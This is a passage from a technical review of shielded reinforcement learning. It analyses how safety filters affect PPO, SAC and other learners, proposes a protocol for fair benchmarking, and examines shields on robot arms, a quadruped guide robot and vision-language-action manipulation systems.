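A likely reason is that PPO is designed for data from its current policy. It compares each recorded action's probability under the new and old policies, and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and away from those that turned out worse. Suppose the policy proposes 8, the shield replaces it with 4, 4 is recorded, and the result is worse than expected. PPO then moves the policy away from 4, which can push it towards 9 or 10. The shield corrects those actions too, and the cycle repeats.

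The docking data fit this account. In two dimensions with explicit replacement, corrections to these agents' commands averaged 12.8 in size. Two commands within the thrusters' range can differ by at most 2.8, so the policies must have been proposing thrusts far outside that range.

SAC and other off-policy algorithms are designed to learn from data generated by other policies, so recording the safe action causes them fewer problems. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the safe action only with off-policy algorithms. Three of the five algorithms in their benchmark are off-policy, which may be why recording the safe action helped with projection there, while PPO, an on-policy algorithm, failed with projection in the docking tests.

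### The claim that safety and performance separate

Krasowski and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off between safety and performance. For example, a faster car arrives earlier, but its collisions are harder to avoid. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief that safety must limit performance a misconception, and proves that an agent can learn without any knowledge of its shield and still lose no final performance.

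The theorem assumes a perfect shield (a "safety filter" in the paper's terms), which keeps the agent inside the largest set of states from which some policy can keep it safe forever. The shield leaves an action unchanged if it is sure to keep the agent in this set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the set, that the environment and the shield do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded.

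The argument is short. Every action the shielded agent proposes has the effect of some safe action, so it cannot do better than the best safe policy. Every safe action passes unchanged, so the agent can also do exactly what the best safe policy does. The two problems therefore have the same best return. If a learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the shielded environment, then the policy and the shield together satisfy

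$$V_{\text{policy + shield}}(s)\ \ge\ V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon,$$

where $V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ of any policy that never breaks the rule.

"Without any knowledge" means that the agent receives no information about the shield. The shield still corrects the agent's actions throughout training, and the same shield has to stay on afterwards. The theorem holds even if the agent depends completely on the shield, because the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions that the shield corrects.

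The same argument applies to penalties for interventions. An agent with a perfect shield can always avoid the penalty by proposing the action that the shield would have executed, which has the same effect. In theory, then, a penalty removes the dependence without lowering the best possible return, because proposing unsafe actions is no longer optimal. In the two-player Snake experiments described earlier, penalties only reduced the dependence, which shows that a finite training run can end far from the optimum.

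### Tests of the separation claim

Oh and colleagues tested the claim in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In another, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They trained the agents with SAC, using five seeds per method.

The first of two approximate shields uses a neural network to check whether the current state is safe. The second simulates the proposed action followed by a fall-back policy, and allows the action if the car can stop safely. Since a stopped car stays safe in these tasks, the second shield guarantees safety even though the fall-back policy is learned.

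The simulating shield allowed no violations in either task. The neural shield allowed some, but fewer than ordinary SAC or constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits the expected number of violations. Both shielded agents matched or exceeded the final returns of SAC and CPO. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating shield learned much faster and earned significantly more reward than the others. That task rewards driving fast near a circle inside the wall, so an unshielded car wastes many attempts on crashes. In the goal task, the shield helped less because the shortest route is often clear.

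The comparison with SAC is fairer than many because every episode ended at the first violation and the training budgets were equal. It doesn't test the theorem that a shielded agent can equal the best safe policy, however. A higher return after 150,000 steps shows that an agent learned faster, but how close it came to the best possible return is unknown. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, not the learning of the shields in the simulator. The shield that achieved zero violations also needs a simulator it can run from the current state, an advantage it shares with the Atari emulator shields.

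Two papers from autumn 2026 support the view that the shield must be present during training. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a shield for systems with many state variables, includes an ablation in which PPO trains without the shield's corrections. Task return fell because the policy had not adapted to the shield, and safety declined slightly. PPO trained with a finished, fixed shield did about as well as the full method, so a designer may be able to reuse one shield for several policies. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robots that compete in a touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same shield in training and deployment, because the policy then learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

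### When removing the override makes things worse

Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty could provide most of the benefit of an override. *Learning When to Act* reports a different result for agents that choose both a control command and how long to hold it. Holding commands longer reduces communication and increases reward, but it is riskier. The researchers removed the override together with its penalty and trained three agents per setting.

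| System | Average interval with override and penalty | Average interval without |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart with a pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without the override, the cart and the quadrotor also strayed two to three times as far from their target positions. On a quadrotor in three dimensions, removing the override roughly doubled the tilt but left the interval about the same (0.302 s with the override and 0.310 s without).

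The benefit must have come from training, because the deployed override was active in only 0.04% of steps on the cart and never on the three-dimensional quadrotor. The ablation removes both the override and the penalty from training, so it cannot show which was responsible. The penalty was 100 points per intervention, while most other reward terms were around 1.

A second comparison better isolates the override's effect by removing only the override and keeping a penalty for the same predicted danger, with a weight that adjusted during training. In the three simpler systems, the agent without the override had intervals 21% to 52% shorter than the agent with it, and in the worst case it broke the safety condition on 35% of steps. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, where both agents used SAC, it matched the agent with the override and had no violations. A soft penalty can therefore be enough,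 but its success depends on the learning algorithm and on how well the weight settles.

The study also contradicts the conclusion that PPO gains most from an override. On the pendulum, PPO reached an average interval of only about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for a deep Q-network. The study suggests that algorithms with a memory of past experience cope better with rare, very large penalties. Hamilton's penalties were small and frequent, so which type of algorithm does best may depend more on the reward design than on the override.

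### How a reward cost can be consistent with the theorem

The theorem compares a shielded agent with the best policy that never breaks the rule, while most experiments compare it with an unshielded agent that may break it. If breaking the rule increases reward, the shielded agent gets less reward and the theorem still holds. The drone that was allowed no risk from the wind had to fly around the buildings and got less reward than drones that flew between them. This detour is not a loss relative to the theorem's baseline, because every policy with zero risk has to take it.

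A shield that blocks safe actions causes an additional loss of reward that the theorem excludes. Both losses appeared in the gravity environment, where a shield learned transition probabilities from data. A shield given the true probabilities reduced the agent's reward by about 10.5 points, and the learned shield reduced it by a further 11.6. Most of the first loss came from enforcing the rule, since the unshielded agent hardly ever obeyed it. The second came from incomplete knowledge of the environment, and only better information or a less cautious shield can reduce it.

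A shield added after training forces the policy into situations it has not practised, and the *FAITH* ablation shows that this lowers the return. Even with a perfect shield in place from the start, the theorem describes only the end of learning, not how long an agent takes to get there, so a loss measured after a million steps may disappear after ten million.

Oh and colleagues are therefore right that shielding does not have to reduce reward more than the rule itself does. Whether a particular shield does so depends mainly on how many safe actions it blocks, and few designers can build a shield that blocks none outside small simulated worlds.

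### A protocol for fair comparisons

1. Give all agents the same starting states and end every episode at an unrecoverable violation. Then check that the reward does not make an early end attractive, as the standard pendulum reward would.
2. Spend the same effort on tuning each method, including the reward. SAC's failure to dock under rewards chosen for PPO says little about how SAC works with an override.
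3. Include an unshielded agent with a penalty for violations. In the docking tests, it kept to the speed limit far better than agents that had only an override.
4. Test every final policy with the shield on and off, including policies that never trained with one. Otherwise a gap of the kind that untrained-for overrides produced in docking can pass for shield dependence.
5. Report violations, interventions and task success separately, and count violations with the shield on as well. Some docking agents succeeded in 83% of episodes while speeding on most steps, and at least one override did not fully enforce its own limit.
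6. Change one component at a time and state how the agent records corrected actions. Removing an override and its penalty together leaves the cause of any difference open, and the choice of record alone can ruin PPO.
7. Use at least ten seeds and repeat the baseline as a separate batch. Identical docking configurations differed by about 25 percentage points.
8. Count the steps and violations that went into building the shield. The Safety Gymnasium results leave them out.
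9. Say what a claim of "no reward cost" is relative to, and where possible include a shield with an exact model, so that readers can tell the price of the rule from the price of an overcautious shield.

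## Robot simulators and physical robots

Very few shields with a formal guarantee have run on a physical machine. Krasowski and colleagues selected 47 of 620 papers for their survey of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees. Six of the 47 report physical experiments, two each with quadrotors, cars and robot arms. One of the cars was an F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale model race car. The survey includes work up to 2023 and leaves out robots whose safety check gives only a probabilistic guarantee or none.

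Computation is one reason for the small number. Both quadrotor studies used Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, which treats disturbances such as wind as an opponent and finds every state from which the controller can still stay safe. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables. A six-joint arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint.

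Hardware also imposes deadlines, because a real arm keeps moving while a safe command is computed, whereas a simulator can wait. One of the two arm studies replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one, which it found by solving an optimization problem. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, object that the safety guarantee holds only if the solver finds an exact solution in the time available.

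Engineers can check a safety model against a real machine by recording the machine's movements and testing whether each one lies within the range the model predicts. A single movement outside that range disproves the model, but no number of recordings can prove it. A physical experiment with a provably safe shield therefore mainly tests the shield's model.

### An arm that can always stop

Thumm and Althoff designed a shield for a six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person is working. It is a post-shield that replaces unsafe movements with a stop. It works as follows:

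1. Five times a second, the agent chooses an intermediate target position for the joints.
2. A planner turns this target into a trajectory that respects gentle limits on speed and acceleration.
3. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield considers one more step along this trajectory and plans a stopping manoeuvre from the end of that step. The arm would brake as hard as its hardware allows, along the path it was already following.
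4. The shield calculates the space the arm could sweep through before it stops, and the space that any part of the person could reach in the same time.
5. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards, so it always has a verified way to stop, whatever the agent does. The shield avoids the exponential calculation by checking one planned movement at a time instead of working out every safe state in advance.

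The guarantee assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an international standard on machine safeguards. It also assumes that the sensors measure the person's position to within a known error and that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly, although Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method that allows for small deviations.

The settings in their simulation show how much room this requires. A joint turns at up to 2 radians per second and brakes at up to 10 radians per second squared, and the braking takes 0.025 seconds to build up. A stop from full speed therefore takes

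$$\frac{2}{10}+0.025=0.225\ \text{seconds},$$

in which a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 45 centimetres. At a quarter of the speed, the arm stops in 0.075 seconds and the hand covers only 15 centimetres. The arm can therefore work close to a person if it moves slowly.

The frequent checks matter for the same reason, since a shield that checked only once per action would have to allow for almost 0.2 seconds of extra movement, or nearly 40 centimetres. Each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop, well within the 4 milliseconds available. However, a guarantee on hardware depends on the slowest check, which could take much longer than the average.

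### Results with a simulated person

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield only in simulation. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench. In each episode, the software shifted the person's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. The agent learned with soft actor-critic over 6,000 episodes.

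In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. The unshielded agent had a safety-critical collision in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded agent had none. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, and the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. About 25% of the shielded agent's episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target. In the remaining 10% or so, the person walked into the stationary arm.

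In the second experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% during the second half. It never learned to reach the target, because a collision ended the episode and the agent rarely got far enough to discover a route around the person. The gridworld agents that kept falling into lava had a similar problem. The shielded agent learned to move around the person.

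Thumm and Althoff also tried to help the unshielded agent by letting it act 50 or 250 times a second and by adding a large penalty for collisions. Neither change improved its training, and they do not report those results in detail. They do not state how many training runs their curves represent, so the small difference in learning speed may be due to chance.

If the episodes were independent, 6,000 without a safety-critical collision would imply a rate of such collisions below about 0.05% in this simulation. But all of them used the same recording, so they do not test how well the assumptions fit other people. Someone who stumbles or snatches back a hand may exceed 2 metres per second.

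### What counts as a collision

The shielded agent had no safety-critical collisions, but this result depends on the definition of the term. Thumm and Althoff call a collision safe if the person touches the arm after it has stopped. If every contact counted, the shielded agent's collision rate would be about 10%, compared with at least 20% for the unshielded agent.

The definition makes sense because no controller can keep a person from walking into a stationary object, and a rule that the shield cannot enforce would leave it without a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues describe such a definition as a common way to weaken a safety specification, so that unavoidable violations caused by others do not count against the agent. The industrial standard that Thumm and Althoff follow also requires the robot to stop before contact.

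But the definition also does not require the shield to move the arm out of the way, so an arm that stops in someone's path meets the specification even if the person then walks into it. The simulation makes it hard to judge how often this would happen in a workshop, because the recorded person does not react to the arm. A real person would probably see it and step aside in many of these cases.

A robot that must stop before any contact cannot do tasks that require contact, such as handing over a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) therefore adds a second safety mode, in which the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch the person. In both modes, the shield intervenes only if it detects a possible collision, so the arm can otherwise move at full speed.

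Human-Robot Gym has eight simulated tasks in which robot arms work with people. The simulated person's movements are recordings of real people performing those tasks. When the simulated person has to wait for the robot, the software plays part of the recording back and forth at varying speeds so that the person doesn't freeze unnaturally. The researchers tested soft actor-critic agents on six of the tasks, with five random seeds each and the shield active throughout.

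| Task | Safety mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | Stop before contact | Solved |
| Pick and place | Stop before contact | Nearly 100% success with the best training method |
| Lift an object together | Stop before contact | Partly solved |
| Hand an object to a person | Slow down before contact | Partly solved |
| Take an object from a person | Slow down before contact | Not solved |
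| Stack objects together | Stop before contact | Not solved |

The best method for pick and place gave the agent extra reward for acting like a hand-written expert controller, and the agent outperformed the expert. Starting some episodes partway through an expert's run also helped considerably in tasks that give a reward only at the end. The researchers attribute the failures to difficult manipulation and complex human movement. They report success and reward for the shielded agents but not collision rates. The baselines show which tasks an agent can learn under a shield, but because there are no unshielded agents for comparison, they don't show how much the shield reduces reward.

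They also tested whether agents had merely memorized the recordings. For the lifting task, they trained agents on seven recordings and tested them on the other two, repeating this for five splits. Reward and success were only slightly lower on the new recordings. This is an encouraging sign that agents can handle unfamiliar movements, though nine recordings of one task cover little of what people do. The shield's guarantee does not depend on the recordings, since it covers any movement below the speed limit.

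### From the simulator to a real arm

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) extended the arm's shield to other kinds of robots and demonstrated the method on a real six-joint arm in a human environment. The method is meant to reduce the number of emergency stops. A stop is safe, but it can make people nearby uncomfortable and strain the machine, and the robot may need a long time to resume.

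The original shield starts an action and interrupts it if a step fails the check. The new version first checks the whole action and the stop that would follow it. If it finds a possible collision, it uses one of two methods to find another action. "Proactive replacement" draws random alternatives and executes the first one that passes. "Proactive projection" looks for the longest part of the planned movement that stays clear of obstacles. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot executes a neutral one, such as standing still. The original shield keeps running underneath, so the safety guarantee does not depend on these choices.

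Penalizing the agent for emergency stops would be simpler, but the size of the penalty was hard to choose. In a simulated task where a robot must press buttons, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance collapsed. A small constant penalty was enough in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, where the agent only has to stay near a safe resting point. By contrast, a robot that has to travel past obstacles can avoid every intervention by hardly moving.

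Thumm and colleagues claim a formal guarantee for the real arm as well as for the simulation. Their calculation includes bounds on measurement errors, disturbances and time delays, which is an advantage over a shield that assumes perfect sensors, but the guarantee holds only if those bounds are correct. In Human-Robot Gym, the simulator supplies the position and speed of each body part directly. A real arm needs a motion-capture system or another sensor whose tracking error never exceeds the stated bound. A demonstration can show that the shield runs fast enough on hardware, but estimating how often the bounds fail would take many hours of recorded work with different people.

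### A guide robot and its user

The arm's shield has to protect a person who moves independently, whereas a guide robot pulls along the person it has to protect. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) tests a shield on a four-legged robot with a rigid harness. The user gives a direction, such as "forward" or "left", and the robot finds a path and avoids obstacles. The paper does not claim a formal guarantee.

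The safety model has to predict where the user will be after the robot moves. Kim and colleagues let the user lag behind. After each robot step, the position of the user relative to the robot is

$$o_{t+1}=\alpha\,\hat o_{t+1}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar o,$$

where $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the relative position if the user had not moved yet, $\bar o$ is the user's normal position relative to the robot, and $\alpha$ measures how slowly the user reacts. Suppose the user normally walks 60 centimetres behind the robot and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the robot moves forward 30 centimetres, the gap briefly grows to 90, and the model predicts that the user closes it to 75.

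Three blind or visually impaired people and six sighted people wearing eye masks walked with the robot to provide data for the model. The model's prediction error was about 30% lower when the researchers fitted it to each person separately than when they used one set of parameters for everyone, so they trained a separate policy for each user. The model works poorly when people do something unusual, such as stopping to chat.

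For every possible action, the shield draws a boundary around the current and predicted positions of the robot and the user, including the space between them. If the lidar, a laser distance sensor, detects an obstacle inside the boundary, the shield treats the action as unsafe and multiplies its probability by a suppression factor. A factor of 0 blocks the action, as an ordinary pre-shield does. A factor of 0.5 halves the action's weight, and a factor of 1 turns the shield off.

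The researchers varied this factor during training, then tested the policies in simulated buildings, with ideal sensors and with added noise. They tested all the shielded policies with a factor of 0.

| Factor during training | Ideal sensors: episodes without a collision | Ideal sensors: collisions per episode | Noisy sensors: episodes without a collision | Noisy sensors: collisions per episode |
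|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | training diverged | – | training diverged | – |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.04 | 68% | 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.46 | 84% | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 1.80 | 64% | 2.52 |
| 1 (shield only in tests) | 92% | 1.40 | 72% | 3.16 |
| 1 (no shield in tests either) | 32% | 8.20 | 52% | 3.96 |

Adding the shield only after training reduced collisions per episode by 83% with ideal sensors, but by just 20% with noisy sensors. The shield looks one step ahead and compares distances with fixed thresholds, so an error in a distance reading can directly cause a wrong decision. With noisy sensors, the policy trained with a factor of 0.1 had slightly more collisions per episode than the policy without a shield, although more of its episodes were free of collisions.

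Small differences between these policies could easily be due to chance. The shares of collision-free episodes are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 or 50 test episodes per setting. The gap between 84% and 68% would then be four or eight episodes. The shield's benefit with ideal sensors is too large to dismiss as chance, but the best factor for training is uncertain.

The divergence at a factor of 0 is surprising because completely blocking unsafe actions sped up learning in the gridworlds. Kim and colleagues think the agent did not explore enough. In a narrow corridor, the boundary around both the robot and the user may touch a wall for almost every action, leaving the agent little to try except standing still. The gridworld shields blocked only dangerous moves, whereas a rough geometric check also blocks many harmless ones, and the agent may need a small chance of trying those to learn.

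Even with ideal sensors, every shielded policy had some collisions. Kim and colleagues name the lidar's blind spots as one cause. A rule about distances cannot help the robot avoid an obstacle that the lidar does not detect.

### Three walks through a building

Kim and colleagues trained the policy for the real robot with a suppression factor of 0.5, then set the factor to 0 for the tests. A sighted person wearing an eye mask completed three indoor routes of 146, 130 and 121 metres without a collision. The user sometimes called for a turn too early or too late, and the robot compensated. When the user neared a wall or an obstacle, the shield made the robot more likely to step sideways. In two other scenarios, a policy without a shield failed when it encountered curtains or large boxes absent from its training, while a policy with the shield got past them.

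Three successful routes are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, collisions could still occur on up to 63% of such routes. Measured by distance, 397 metres without a collision is compatible with a rate as high as about one collision per 130 metres. The trials also involved only one user, and none of the blind participants who provided data for the model took part. The trials do show that the system can work outside the simulator, which was not obvious given how much simulated noise had weakened the shield.

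The scenarios with curtains and boxes show an advantage of checking geometry separately from the policy. The shield needs only a distance reading, so it can stop the robot in front of an object the policy has never encountered.

### A shield that relies on camera images

*CarryOn*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), depends more heavily on perception because its shield has to find obstacles in camera images. The system controls a robot arm that handles household objects. The arm's policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. They learned from demonstrations instead of trial and error, and CarryOn leaves them unchanged. The study therefore provides evidence about adding a post-shield at deployment but cannot show how a shield affects reinforcement learning.

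The shield cannot simply keep the gripper away from everything, because the robot has to touch the object it picks up. It works in five steps:

1. A language model identifies the target object and its destination from the instruction.
2. Image-recognition software finds both in the camera image, and a depth measurement turns the image into points in space.
3. The shield exempts the target, the surface under it and the destination from the collision check where the task requires contact. All other points count as obstacles, including any the software could not identify.
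4. A simple model of the arm's response predicts where the gripper and any carried object will be during the next five actions, which take a quarter of a second.
5. The arm executes only the actions before the first one that would bring it within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. If even the first action would do so, the arm retreats a short way and the shield checks again with new images.

Treating unidentified points as obstacles is cautious, but an error in the second step can still make the shield fail. If the software mistakes part of a glass for the target, the exemption lets the gripper touch the glass. Wang and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee.

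The researchers tested the shield in LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to avoid obstacles on a table or in the air. Each combination of policy and shield ran for 900 episodes. One baseline was VLSA, an earlier shield based on barrier functions, which limit how quickly the robot may approach the edge of a safe region. The researchers had to adapt VLSA to this benchmark, so its results may not represent its best performance.

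Each cell below gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, the percentage that succeeded without one, and the percentage in which the arm stayed safe but did not complete the task.

| Policy | No shield | VLSA | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAct | 69.3; 4.3; 26.4 | 44.8; 13.0; 42.2 | 26.1; 13.9; 60.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4; 6.9; 31.7 | 42.0; 12.3; 45.7 | 17.2; 14.8; 68.0 |
| π0.5 | 71.1; 6.7; 22.2 | 49.8; 12.7; 37.5 | 22.7; 14.6; 62.7 |
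| π0.5, fine-tuned for safety | 52.6; 25.3; 22.1 | 37.7; 25.4; 36.9 | 6.1; 25.6; 68.3 |

The last policy had additional training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. This reduced violations from 71.1% to 52.6%, while adding CarryOn's shield to the original π0.5 reduced them to 22.7%. Combining the two reduced them to 6.1%. The shield was much more effective than the extra training at avoiding contact, but the training increased safe success more, from 6.7% to 25.3%.

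For OpenVLA-OFT, replacing VLSA with CarryOn's shield reduced violations from 42.0% to 17.2%, but safe success rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%. That increase is about 22 episodes out of 900 and could be due to chance. In most of the episodes where the change prevented a violation, the robot still failed at its task. The driving shields similarly turned collisions into abandoned manoeuvres, but those cars still completed most of their manoeuvres.

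These figures do not show how much the shield lowers reward, because they leave out tasks that the robot completed despite a violation. A run in which the robot knocks over a cup and then delivers the carrot counts only as a violation. The shield reduced overall task success substantially if many of the unshielded violations were of this kind, but only slightly if the unshielded robot usually failed after a collision.

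The conflict between reducing violations and succeeding safely is clearer in one group of tests. At the hardest level of avoiding obstacles in the air, the fine-tuned policy succeeded safely in 29.3% of episodes with VLSA and 16.0% with CarryOn's shield. However, it violated a constraint in 54.0% of episodes with VLSA and only 3.3% with CarryOn's shield. A comparison of violations alone would not show VLSA's higher rate of safe success.

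The shield's timing would be a problem around people. Perception took about 171 milliseconds on average, the policy 48 and the collision check 21. If these steps run one after another, the images are about 240 milliseconds old when the arm starts to move. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 48 centimetres in that time, seven times the distance the shield keeps from obstacles. The delay matters little for a stationary box, but it would be far too long under the assumptions of the arm shield that Thumm and Althoff designed.

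### Trials on a real arm

Wang and colleagues also tested the system on a Franka Research 3 arm with one external camera and one wrist camera. The policy had learned to move a carrot with no obstacles in the scene. When the researchers added an obstacle, the arm completed the task without touching it in all 20 runs with the shield and in none of the 20 runs without the shield.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the shield works in this setup. However, the unshielded policy is a weak baseline, because nothing in its training for this task gave it a reason to avoid obstacles. A policy trained with obstacles might have avoided many of the contacts on its own. After 20 successful runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to similar objects, lighting and obstacles. Even at the 6.1% violation rate found over 900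 simulated episodes, an arm would complete 20 runs without a violation about 28% of the time.

A shield can prevent collisions but cannot pick up a dropped object, so CarryOn has a separate recovery procedure. A second model detects from camera images when the task has failed. The software then pauses the policy, finds the object again, and has the arm grasp it and carry it close to its destination, where the policy resumes.

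In one test, an operator took the object from the gripper and put it down in one of five places, in one of two orientations. Each version of the system had 20 runs. The policy completed the task in 3 runs alone, 9 with the basic recovery procedure, and 18 with a revised one. The revised procedure reaches 2 centimetres lower and can make up to three attempts instead of one, with new images for each.

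The researchers lowered the grasp and allowed extra attempts at the same time, so the results do not show whether the lower grasp helped. If each attempt of the basic procedure has an independent 45% chance of success, three attempts succeed with probability $1-0.55^3\approx0.83$, or in about 17 of 20 runs. The extra attempts could account for nearly all of the improvement. But repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the extra attempts may have helped less than this calculation suggests, and the lower grasp may still have contributed.

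In simulation, Wang and colleagues report that recovery raised task completion from 13% to 80% of 200 episodes in which the arm lost its grip. The basic recovery procedure reached 29%. After each round, a language model examined some of the failures and revised the procedure, and the system then repeated only the episodes it had failed. An episode counts towards the 80% if any of the three rounds succeeded, whereas the policy without recovery had a single round. The revisions solved many earlier failures, but the result does not show that the final procedure would succeed in 80% of new episodes.

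Recovery may also be unsafe in ways that these success rates do not measure. In the published algorithm, the shield checks the actions that the policy proposes. The recovery procedure moves the arm while the policy is paused, and the algorithm lists no shield check for those movements. A robot that recovers often would therefore spend more time moving without the protection measured in the shielding trials.
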